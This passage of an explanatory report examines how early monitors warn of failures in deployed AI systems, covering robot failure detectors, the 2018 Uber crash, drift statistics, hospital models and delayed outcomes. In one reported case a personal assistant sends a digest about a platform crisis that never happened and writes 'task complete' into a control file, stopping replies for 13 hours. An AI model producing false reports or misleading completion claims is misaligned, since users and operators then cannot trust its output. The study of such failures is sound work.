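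In robot studies, elapsed time alone can flag failures. On one set of tasks, it would have caught every failure at a false alarm rate of 10 percent. Counting only alarms raised within the length of the shortest successful run removes this advantage. But the team did not mark when failures began, so some of the counted alarms may still have come too late to save the run.

The monitor takes about 2 milliseconds per plan on one core of a small onboard computer. The simulated policy planned every half second, so waiting for the next plan delays an alarm far more than the calculation does.

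The evidence from real robots is more limited. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs by four policies, in which the task or policy version switched without notice. After a switch, the streaming monitor's within-task AUROC averaged 0.656 with relearning and 0.536 without it. In the first ten runs after a switch, both versions scored 0.53, so relearning did not help when the operator knew least about the new conditions. Before any switch, the monitor scored 0.56 with relearning and 0.62 without it.

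The study gives no false alarm rate for the real robots because it had only five calibration runs per stream. By the formula above, five runs can't support a target false alarm rate below 1 in 6, and the team set its alarm at 50 percent.

If the operator stops a robot whenever the monitor raises an alarm, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded, so the outcome needed to train the monitor is missing.

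### Before or after the onset?

FIPER measures alarm times from the start of the run, and the streaming monitor's alarms count as early if they come by the time the shortest successful run would have ended. Neither method measures lead time, which requires someone to mark when each failure begins.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, measured lead time most directly. They argue that SAFE learns from misleading labels because it treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the early part when the robot was still performing well. Their monitor is trained to give failed runs a higher peak score than successful ones, and to keep scores lower before the sharpest jump in a failed run than after it. Its only labels are the outcomes of the runs, so it has to learn to find the moment of failure itself.

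The team had GPT-5.2 mark the onset of failure in videos of two policies doing ten long simulated tasks. When the monitor was set to raise false alarms in 15 to 25 percent of successful runs, its alarms came before the onset by an average of 2 to 8 percent of the run's length, or 0.6 to 2.3 seconds in a 30-second run. The neural network version of SAFE that came closest to the monitor in accuracy raised its alarms after the onset in three of four settings, by up to 27 percent of the run's length, or about 8 seconds in a 30-second run.

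These leads are so short that errors in marking when a failure began matter. Four researchers agreed with GPT-5.2's onset times in 91 percent of their ratings, but they saw its answers before judging and were told to accept small differences in time. A lead of 2 percent could be within that tolerance. The average leads also leave out failures that the monitor missed.

A second of warning is still enough for an automatic response. Park and colleagues had one policy propose several plans at each decision and carry out the one with the lowest failure score, which raised task success from 83.4 to 87.4 percent. Their monitor took a thousandth of a second per judgement. A vision-language model that watched the video took 2.3 seconds, so its warning would have come too late.

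Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, went through 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went off course and when it recovered, if it did. This first departure can come before the onset Park and colleagues used, which was the first irreversible or clearly unrecoverable mistake, so an alarm may have to come sooner to count as a warning.

FailureSpot first trains on rough signs of trouble in the planned movements, such as freezing or swinging about, and then on human labels for a small share of runs. On new tasks with the policy π0, it distinguished failing moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.766 for SAFE. With the policy OpenVLA, it did slightly worse than SAFE. At its most accurate threshold, the average alarm time was earlier than the average onset of failure. Ma and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the test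 results, and the averages don't show how many individual alarms came early. They report neither a lead time in seconds nor a single false alarm rate.

Huang and colleagues measured only the delay after the onset. Their monitor for surgical robots predicts what the camera should show a few frames later, given the movements the robot was told to make, and raises an alarm when the actual image doesn't match. They tested it without patients, on 320 failed runs of four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back artificial tissue.

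Using a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 95.6 percent of failures, on average 0.98 seconds after they began (a lead time of −0.98 seconds). Alarms before the onset did not count as detections, so the headline figures can't show whether the monitor ever raised an alarm before a failure began.

The delay varied a lot with the type of failure. The alarm took 0.07 seconds for simulated blood on the lens, 0.44 for a dropped needle, 1.77 for an insecure grip on the needle and 3.44 for an unusual starting position. Failures that the team caused on purpose were also easier to catch than those that arose naturally (98.7 percent versus 87.8 percent).

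The camera's position mattered even more than the type of failure. With a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace, the same method caught only 46.2 percent of failures.

| Monitor | Where the timing starts | Result | False alarm rate per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, step-by-step threshold | Start of the run | Average alarm 30% of the way through the maximum time | 35% |
| Streaming monitor | Shortest successful run | 48% of failures flagged before it | 7.3% by that time |
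| Park and colleagues | Onset, marked by GPT-5.2 | Average alarm 2–8% of the run before it | Targets of 15–25% |
| FailureSpot | Onset, marked by people | Average alarm before the average onset | No single figure |
| Surgical monitor | Onset, marked by three annotators for half of the failures | Average alarm 0.98 seconds after it | 2.5% |

The monitor with the lowest false alarm rate over whole runs was also the only one to raise its alarms after the failure had begun. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but change detection theory predicts this pattern. A one-second delay may still be acceptable in surgery if the robot stops before a loose needle does damage.

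### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental self-driving system, with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

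The investigation's findings can be used to check whether each signal came early enough for the car to stop. The stopping-distance formula from the section on latency gives about 21 metres for a car at 40 miles per hour (17.9 metres per second) that brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared with no delay. At that speed the car covers 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, so full braking had to begin about 1.2 seconds before the impact to avoid it. The last column subtracts those 1.2 seconds from the warning time. The result is rough because it assumes a constant speed until the brakes engage.

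| Seconds before impact | What happened | Usable lead time for full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg | 4.4 seconds |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | It changes her label several times, for example between vehicle and "other" | 4.4 to 0.3 seconds |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around what it treats as a stationary object | 0.3 seconds |
| 1.2 | The system has now identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and recognises an emergency | 0 seconds |
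| 0.2 | It alerts the driver that it has begun a controlled slowdown | −1.0 seconds |
| 0 | Impact | |

The time of first detection comes from the NTSB's findings, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Smart Cities Dive reports the changing labels and when the system recognised the emergency. The swerve plan and the alert to the driver come from *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the crash.

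Two signals came early enough. The first detection left more than four seconds, but it was hardly an alarm on its own, because a car detects objects beside the road all the time. The changing labels were more informative because they showed that the system could not reliably interpret something ahead of it, much as contradictory plans do in a robot arm. Whether they would have made a good alarm depends on how often labels also changed for objects that never entered the car's path. One crash isn't enough to estimate that rate, which would require records of uneventful driving and near-collisions across a fleet.

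The changing labels were harmful because, as *Blind Spot* explains, each change made the software discard its record of where Herzberg had been. It therefore kept treating her as a newly found object and did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

By the time the system was sure of a collision, only immediate full braking could have stopped the car. By the same rough arithmetic, full braking after a delay of 0.2 seconds would have cut the speed at impact to about 16 miles per hour, which might have reduced the harm. But the car had no automatic response strong enough for the emergency. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering in the self-driving system because these functions behaved erratically. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking,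 which was incompatible with the self-driving system.

That left the driver, who was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut safety drivers from two per car to one. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for even an attentive person to react.

A useful takeover request would have had to come much earlier. If a driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the scene and press the brake, the alert has to come at least 3.2 seconds before the impact. At that point the system had not yet predicted a collision, and the only sign of trouble was that the object's label kept changing. In such a case, a takeover warning has to rely on signs of unreliable perception, so it will inevitably interrupt the driver for some objects that turn out to be harmless.

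Uber later changed the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That would have been early enough by a wide margin. But this claim rests on Uber's own reconstruction of a crash it already knew about, and it doesn't show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily.

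## Do drift statistics show that decisions are about to get worse?

A robot monitor judges one run at a time, whereas a drift statistic compares a batch of recent cases, usually a day's or a week's worth, with an older batch from a period when the system worked well. It gives one number for the whole batch, so it can't flag individual decisions. It can show that the cases have changed, but in hospitals such changes have tended either to coincide with a loss of accuracy or to persist for years with little connection to it. The best evidence that drift statistics give early warning comes from simulations in which the cases changed gradually.

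### Changed inputs and changed answers

In covariate drift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, after Monday's software update at the online shop, more orders reached the agent without a purchase date, but a ten-week-old purchase was still too old for a refund.

In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the right answer changes. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 to 14 days and nobody updates the agent. A refund on day 20 used to be right and is now wrong, even though the requests look the same.

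A statistic computed only from inputs can't detect that second change, whatever its formula or batch size. The operator needs some of the correct answers to detect it, and these often arrive late. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), practitioners monitor inputs because of this delay, even though input drift correlates only weakly with loss of performance.

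Input drift can also be harmless. A Christmas sale may double the share of toys among the shop's returns without making any refund harder to judge.

### Three ways to compare batches

The population stability index (PSI) sorts cases into groups, or bins, and compares the share of cases in each:

**PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)**

The shop's purchase dates need only two bins, present and missing. The share of orders with a date fell from 98 to 88 percent, which contributes −0.10 × ln(0.88 / 0.98) = 0.011 to the PSI. The share without one rose from 2 to 12 percent, which contributes 0.10 × ln(0.12 / 0.02) = 0.179. The PSI is 0.19. Many operators set the alarm at 0.2, so the broken lookup would just miss triggering it, even though missing dates had become six times as common.

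The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on one numerical feature at a time and needs no bins. For every value, it compares the share of old cases at or below that value with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap. If 60 percent of past returns were for orders less than ten days old, but only 45 percent of this week's are, the gap there is 15 percentage points.

Whether that triggers an alarm depends on the number of cases. With a large reference batch and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the gap must exceed about 1.36 / √n, where n is the size of the new batch. That is 19 points for 50 cases, 10 points for 200 and 1 point for 20,000. A busy service can therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter.

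Kernel tests compare whole records. The most common one, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a formula for the similarity of any two records:

**MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches**

A kernel test compares two batches of records, and its result is close to zero if both come from the same population. To judge how large a value chance alone could produce, the software shuffles the records between the batches many times and recalculates. The test can detect new combinations, such as expensive items returned by new customers, even when prices and customers each look normal on their own.

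### False alarms when nothing has changed

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested these methods on Adult Income, a standard dataset of census records with 14 features. In the first experiment, Singh drew a random batch from the reference data for each of 30 simulated days, so every alarm was false. In the second, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data over ten days.

The comparison also covered LSDD, a relative of MMD that compares estimated densities, and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The detection rate below is the share of drift days with an alarm, and delays are measured from the start of the drift. All figures are averages over five repetitions.

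| Method | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 150 | Batches of 200 | Detection rate and delay, 10-year shift | Detection rate and delay, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 66%, 3.6 days | 84%, 2.6 days |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 68%, 4.2 days | 90%, 2.0 days |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 48%, 5.8 days | 74%, 3.6 days |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 46%, 6.4 days |
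| MMD | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 cases and none with batches of 300 or more. MMD was quiet on healthy days but also never detected the drift, probably because a change in one feature out of 14 hardly affects the similarity of whole records. Singh did not measure whether any model became less accurate, so the delays can't be converted into lead times.

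PSI raises so many alarms in small batches because random variation alone makes it positive. When nothing has changed and the reference batch is much larger than the new one, its average value is:

**average PSI without drift ≈ (number of bins − 1) / batch size**

With Singh's ten bins and 50 cases, that is 9 / 50 = 0.18, just under the alarm threshold of 0.2. Each feature has about a 35 percent chance of exceeding the threshold on a given day. If an alarm on any of the 14 features counts, there will be one almost every day.

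The formula doesn't account for all of Singh's results, though. It predicts alarms on about 7 of 30 days with batches of 100 and almost none with batches of 150, but Singh counted 29 and 12. The extra alarms probably come from features with rare values, which leave some bins nearly empty and make the logarithm in the PSI very large. An operator can avoid both problems by setting the threshold from healthy batches of the same size instead of using 0.2 everywhere.

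The paper's tables don't support its conclusions about the Bonferroni correction. Testing 14 features makes a false alarm more likely than testing one, so statisticians often apply this correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Singh concludes that it substantially reduced false alarms but made the tests less sensitive. However, the false alarm counts are identical with and without the correction for all three tests at all ten batch sizes, and the tables don't give detection rates with the correction. The paper also gives the corrected threshold as about 0.007, but 0.05 / 14 is about 0.0036.

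The table may not include the uncorrected results. At a threshold of 0.05, a kernel test run once a day should raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 healthy days. MMD averaged 0.18 false alarms across the ten batch sizes, close to the 0.21 expected at a threshold of 0.007. If both sets of figures come from the stricter threshold, the KS, MMD and LSDD tests would raise more false alarms and detect more drift at 0.05 than the table shows.

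### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Even an alarm about real drift may not help an operator find the models that are getting worse. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight prediction tasks affected by the COVID-19 pandemic. A kernel test and a classifier trained to recognise new data both flagged all eight. But the size of the measured shift had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss in coverage, where coverage is the share of cases in which a model's set of possible answers includes the right one. The correlation is uncertain with only eight tasks, but a test that flags all of them can't show which ones need attention.

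More accurate drift detection does not necessarily improve a model that learns continuously from new data. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) compared 29 combinations of data, model and detector. More correct alarms were associated with a higher error rate in 12 of them and a lower error rate in only two. This is a correlation, and it depended on how the study matched alarms to drifts, but it is a reason not to retrain automatically after every alarm.

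Two newer methods are designed to raise an alarm only when drift makes a model less accurate. One checks for disagreement between models and needs no labeled data, while the other uses a few labels.

### Disagreement between models

The training data usually leave some answers open. Many slightly different models can fit them equally well, and these models agree on familiar cases but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps:

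1. Train a model whose last layer holds a range of plausible values, so that the software can draw many versions of the model from it.
2. Take a healthy batch, measure how often each version disagrees with the main model, and record the highest rate. Repeat this for many healthy batches.
3. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if its highest rate exceeds, say, 90 percent of those from healthy batches.

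Suppose that in nine out of ten healthy batches of 50 refund requests, the version that differs most from the main model does so on at most six requests. If that number reaches eleven in a new batch, D3M raises an alarm. But if the only change is that customers return more toys, and all versions handle toy returns the same way, it should not raise one.

The team tested D3M on three datasets in which the shift was known to make the model less accurate. All methods had a target false alarm rate of 10 percent per batch. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the original training data and trains new models during monitoring.

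| Source of the shift | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Kernel test, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% | 27% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% | 5% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% | 69% |

Ten or twenty cases were often too few, and the heart results varied widely between repetitions. On the heart data, a plain classifier that separated old records from new caught 98 percent of batches of 50, more than either disagreement method. D3M should have an advantage when a shift is harmless. The team trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. The model's accuracy barely changed in later years, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the comparison methods. These tests measured wrong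 predictions, not harm to patients, and did not record whether an alarm came before accuracy fell.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that under harmless drift the false alarm rate exceeds its target by at most a small amount that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. The proof covers an idealised version of D3M that chooses between two answers. The bound applies to each batch, so an operator who checks once a day at a 10 percent target should still expect a false alarm about every ten days.

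The theory assumes that the right answers don't change. If the shop shortens its return period, every version of the model will agree on the old answer, and nothing will trigger D3M's alarm. D3M can also miss harmful drift when the main model was poorly trained, because the versions then disagree so much on healthy data that further disagreement doesn't stand out.

### A few right answers and many predictions

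An operator who can check some decisions doesn't need that assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few checked cases with many unchecked ones. A second model guesses the right answers for all of them, and the checked cases show how far off its guesses are. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

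**estimated error = error on unchecked cases, by the second model's answers + (true error − error by the second model's answers) on checked cases**

Suppose the second model's answers imply that the shop's agent is wrong in 8 percent of 1,500 unchecked refunds. On 100 checked refunds, they imply an error rate of 9 percent, but the true rate is 12 percent. The corrected estimate for the unchecked refunds is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11 percent.

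The monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and calculates a cautious lower limit for the true average. It raises an alarm when that limit exceeds the normal error rate, also estimated cautiously, by more than a chosen tolerance. If the true average stays within the tolerance, the chance of any false alarm during the whole deployment, however long it lasts, stays below a chosen level, which was 25 percent in most of the tests. This guarantee holds for any kind of drift, even if the second model is poor, but the operator must check a random sample of cases at every step.

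The drawback is that the alarm comes late. In the tests, each step had one checked case and 15 unchecked ones. When the team gradually added noise to images, the average error crossed the limit at step 600 and the alarm came at about step 760. A monitor that used only the checked cases raised its alarm at about step 800, and one that used only the unchecked cases never raised an alarm. In a test with a language model, harder questions began at step 200, the average error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. The lead times were about −160 and −220 steps. Both tests counted wrong answers but did not measure harm.

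The delay occurs because the method raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the limit has already been crossed. A better second model shortens the delay somewhat. With GPT-4.1 in that role, the alarm in the language model test came at about step 450. An operator can also set the tolerance well below the error rate that would cause serious trouble, so that the alarm comes before errors reach that rate.

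A long healthy period lengthens the delay, because the monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment. If a system has an error rate of 5 percent for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20 percent, the average takes another 500 steps to reach 10 percent. Restarting the average regularly would shorten this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### When drift comes before the errors

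*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tested when a drift alarm comes before a model's answers get worse. The models classified networks, such as groups of linked payments, and a second program estimated which links each model relied on. A monitor raised an alarm when that reliance changed.

The idea is that a model may be able to recognise a case by either of two patterns. If the first slowly disappears, the model starts relying on the second, and its answers stay right until the second disappears too. A drift warning's lead time can't be longer than the period when the model relies on the second pattern and still answers correctly.

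In simulations of four kinds of gradual change, with 30 runs each, the median alarm came 8 to 14.5 steps before the models' coverage fell below its target. When both patterns disappeared at once, the median lead was zero. The lead also depended on whether a model had a strong second pattern. For models that had one, the median lead was 29 steps when the links of the first pattern disappeared. For models without one, the alarm usually came too late across the gradual changes, at a median of 3.5 steps after coverage fell below its target.

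These results are partly post hoc, because the researchers added a second statistic after the original monitor raised its alarm 14 steps late for one of the four gradual changes. The addition fixed that problem, but the combined monitor raised a false alarm in one of ten new runs with a harmless change. The original statistic also missed a change in background links that pushed coverage below its target in all 30 runs.

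On real Bitcoin transactions with artificial gradual drift, the original statistic gave a median lead of 27 steps and no false alarms in 15 healthy runs. But the data also included a real event, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market, after which the model missed many illicit transactions. None of the monitors that didn't use the right answers warned of it in 15 repetitions. Both tests measured wrong classifications rather than harm.

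A statistic trained on past failures can do better when failures repeat. *LEAD-Drift* (2026) describes a risk score for failures in network services. The score flagged every failure in the test data, an average of 54 minutes ahead, with 0.81 false alarms a day. But it was trained on examples of failure, so the result doesn't show that general drift statistics would give the same warning.

Input drift may still become detectable sooner than a rise in errors. In *DriftGuard* (2026), which monitors supply-chain forecasts, statistical tests detected drift 6 days after it began, while a detector based on forecast errors took 12 days. The statistical tests also raised more false alarms, and even they may have detected the drift too late to prevent bad forecasts.

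### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the longest records of drift in deployed models. But Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), who monitor 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, note in *State of the AI* that few practical reports exist.

In the best-known case, the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals used to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), began to raise far more alerts as COVID-19 spread in early 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives weekly alert counts. The last column is calculated from those counts, using "alert" and "no alert" as the two bins and the week three weeks before the first COVID-19 case as the reference.

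| Days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | Reference |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 0.00 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 0.00 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 0.03 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 0.10 |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 0.14 |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, yet the PSI would never have reached 0.2. A significance test would probably have detected the change by day 7, because with 8,600 patients chance alone rarely moves the share by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A fixed PSI threshold of 0.2 is too sensitive for samples of 50 cases and not sensitive enough for samples of thousands.

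The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had warned that there were too many. These counts don't show whether the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a drift monitor on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor applied a kernel test to the outputs of a model that predicted deaths within two weeks. It flagged a shift in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 wave and Ontario's lockdown, but did not flag a 2015 switch to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. Other shifts it flagged came with less accurate predictions, but the study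 gives no lead times.

The US Veterans Health Administration scores over 5 million veterans a year for their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for December of each year. Among veterans with the highest 10 percent of scores, precision fell from 18.3 percent in 2016 to 14.3 percent in 2020. The higher false alarm rate meant that about 18,288 more veterans were wrongly flagged as high-risk. The study did not measure whether these errors harmed anyone.

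Here input drift seems to have lagged the decline in precision. Kolla and colleagues found no notable input drift between 2016 and 2018, and most of the drift they did find, in inputs such as office visits and telehealth use, came between December 2019 and December 2020. By their yearly counts, precision had already fallen from 18.4 percent for the December 2018 scores to 15.7 percent for the December 2019 scores, more than half of its total decline.

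The main cause was a drop in the share of veterans who went into hospital or died, from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. Input statistics don't measure this share. If the detection and false alarm rates had stayed at their 2016 levels, the drop alone would have lowered precision to about 14.9 percent, which accounts for most of the decline. When the researchers removed the drifting inputs and retrained the model, its performance declined just as much.

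A drift statistic can also have the opposite problem and signal drift almost all the time. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits to an Australian emergency department from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need a hospital bed. They tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25, a common threshold for severe drift, in all but one of the 24 quarters. Each quarter had about 19,000 visits, too many for random variation to explain PSI values this high.

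The average error in the number of beds the model predicted rose from almost zero in training to 7.4 a day. An operator relying on AUROC might have missed this and dismissed the drift as harmless, because AUROC measures only ranking and averaged 0.875, slightly higher than in training. The worst quarter was early 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave. By then the drift alarm had been on almost constantly for four years, so it couldn't indicate when the forecasts would get worse.

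Retraining every six months, without waiting for an alarm, reduced the bed error to 4.0 a day. Subasri and colleagues found that updating their model after a drift alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. However, their reported AUROC gain of 0.44 over a model that was never updated is hard to accept at face value. It would mean that the old model had dropped to 0.56 or lower, although it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of patients.

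## How late do incidents, complaints and true outcomes confirm harm?

Drift tests check inputs because true outcomes arrive late, and the delay depends on the decision. A bank may learn of a stolen card within a day, but a lender can wait seven years to find out how many of one year's mortgages will default. Complaints, reversed decisions, unpaid loans, audit findings, incident reports and recalls are lagging indicators, and some harms never produce any of them.

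### How long the signals take

Card fraud has one of the shortest measured delays. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long investigators took to block a card after its first fraudulent payment. Investigators blocked about 1 percent of the cards within an hour, 30 percent within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90 percent of the cards had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud. Blocking a card therefore confirms a loss after it has happened, but can still prevent further losses.

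A customer whose refund the online shop wrongly refuses has a reason to complain, but the customer who wrongly received $240 does not. Complaints and appeals will therefore reveal wrong refusals much sooner than wrong approvals, but they still undercount wrong refusals. If 200 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and 5 percent of the affected customers appeal successfully, the shop sees ten reversals and may conclude that 1 percent of its refusals are wrong, rather than 20 percent.

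Appeals can also be slow. A tribunal held Air Canada liable in February 2024, about 15 months after its chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist. Recalls can come late even after a widely known accident. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, about five weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the usual delay in learning true outcomes at 12 to 36 months for credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. The fraud delay is longer than the time it takes to block a card, probably because a disputed payment can take months to settle. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that payment companies often wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model.

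| Lagging signal | Delay | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators block a card | 30% within a day, a large majority within 7–10 days | First fraudulent payment |
| Recall of Cruise's robotaxis | About 5 weeks | The accident |
| Final outcome of a suspected fraud | 30–180 days | The payment |
| Ruling on Air Canada's chatbot | About 15 months | The chatbot's answer |
| Outcome of a loan | 12–36 months, longer for mortgages | The loan |

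How late an audit finds a fault depends mostly on the audit schedule. If a fault is equally likely to arise on any day and a yearly audit always finds it, the average delay is six months.

### Why new loans look safe

A lender that counts every loan that has not yet defaulted as good will tend to see its newest loans as the safest, because they have had the least time to default. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 4.2 million American mortgages. The outcome was default within seven years, so the study measured real losses as well as wrong predictions. Models trained on the defaults seen so far predicted default rates that were far too low for the six most recent years of loans. The median error was 66 percent for models trained at the end of each year from 2006 to 2012, and 59 percent for those from 2013 to 2018.

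The basic correction uses older loans to estimate how many defaults are still to come:

**expected final rate = rate so far / share of defaults that normally appear by this age**

If 1.2 percent of a year's loans have defaulted after two years, and 24 percent of all defaults normally appear by then, the expected final rate is 1.2 / 0.24 = 5 percent. Correcting the training data this way cut the error to 26 percent in the later period, but only to 49 percent in the earlier one, which included the housing crisis. Using only loans old enough to have a final outcome gave errors of 78 and 116 percent, worse than making no correction, because default rates had changed so much in the meantime.

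Unfinished outcomes also cause false alarms in drift detectors. Recent loans have had less time to default, so a detector finds fewer defaults among them and wrongly signals that the default rate has fallen. Yin and colleagues prove that these false alarms become more likely as the data grows, because a larger sample makes the difference between old and new loans easier to detect. On the mortgages, a widely used detector raised 15 false alarms. Correcting the outcomes cut that to between two and four, but the detector then missed more real changes.

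The correction assumes that new loans default as quickly as old ones did. In a worked example, loans that default 30 percent faster than usual make the corrected estimate 19 percent too high after two years. The lender could then think defaults are rising when the final rate will fall. Estimating the speed from the new loans would take 58 times as much data for the same precision, so waiting is often the only practical solution.

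However long a lender waits, it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary delay. The estimate of a model's performance is only out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and to the outcome, but it is biased if the decision determines which outcomes become visible. A lender can reduce the bias by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, and the shop can have a person recheck a random sample of refusals.

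While they wait for true outcomes, some operators estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model gives each of 100 borrowers a 95 percent chance of repaying, they assume that 95 will. Operators most need an accurate figure when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that confidence-based estimates then become biased, and typically too favourable.

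### Failures that stayed silent

Some failures could be confirmed the same day, but nobody looks. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied such failures in a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates. Its scheduled jobs, about 40 in all, collect notes, write digests and send them to its user through messaging apps. The study included all 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026 that reached the live system, went on for some time while all the automated indicators looked healthy, and ended with a full written analysis of their causes. It measured software failures, not harm to people.

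In one incident, a malformed character caused several requests to fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages where the assistant's notes should have been. The assistant then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened and sent it as a routine digest. In another, the assistant wrote "task complete" in a file that the surrounding software used as a control switch, and the user received no replies for the next 13 hours.

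The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output found about 70 percent of them, often from a vague impression, such as that a digest looked shallow. The system's 4,286 tests found almost none, partly because Wu included only silent failures, which excludes any that a test catches at once.

Wu also reports that these failures took roughly 10 to 100 times as long to detect as to repair. This ratio comes from Wu's experience, and the study gives no table of repair times to check it against. The 60-day case, a failing backup, also included weeks in which Wu was already looking for the cause. But failures that nobody had noticed by June are missing from the data, so the true delays may be longer.

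Wu's evidence comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger set of incidents, recorded at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers or customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. The generative AI share is lower than Wu's at least partly because it covers all incidents, including those that monitors caught immediately.

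The Microsoft monitors also raised more false alarms for generative AI than for other services, at 11.0 percent against 3.8 percent. These figures appear to be shares of reported incidents, not of healthy cases. Generative AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control. Almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. The study covered service failures, such as slow responses, failed deployments and poor answers, and did not measure harm to customers.

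The delay depends heavily on what has failed. In Bajaj's collection of incidents, the median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure faults, 3 days for safety and compliance failures, and 30 days for faults in the evaluation. Each group has at most 13 incidents and Bajaj did the labelling, so the order of the groups is more reliable than the exact times.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

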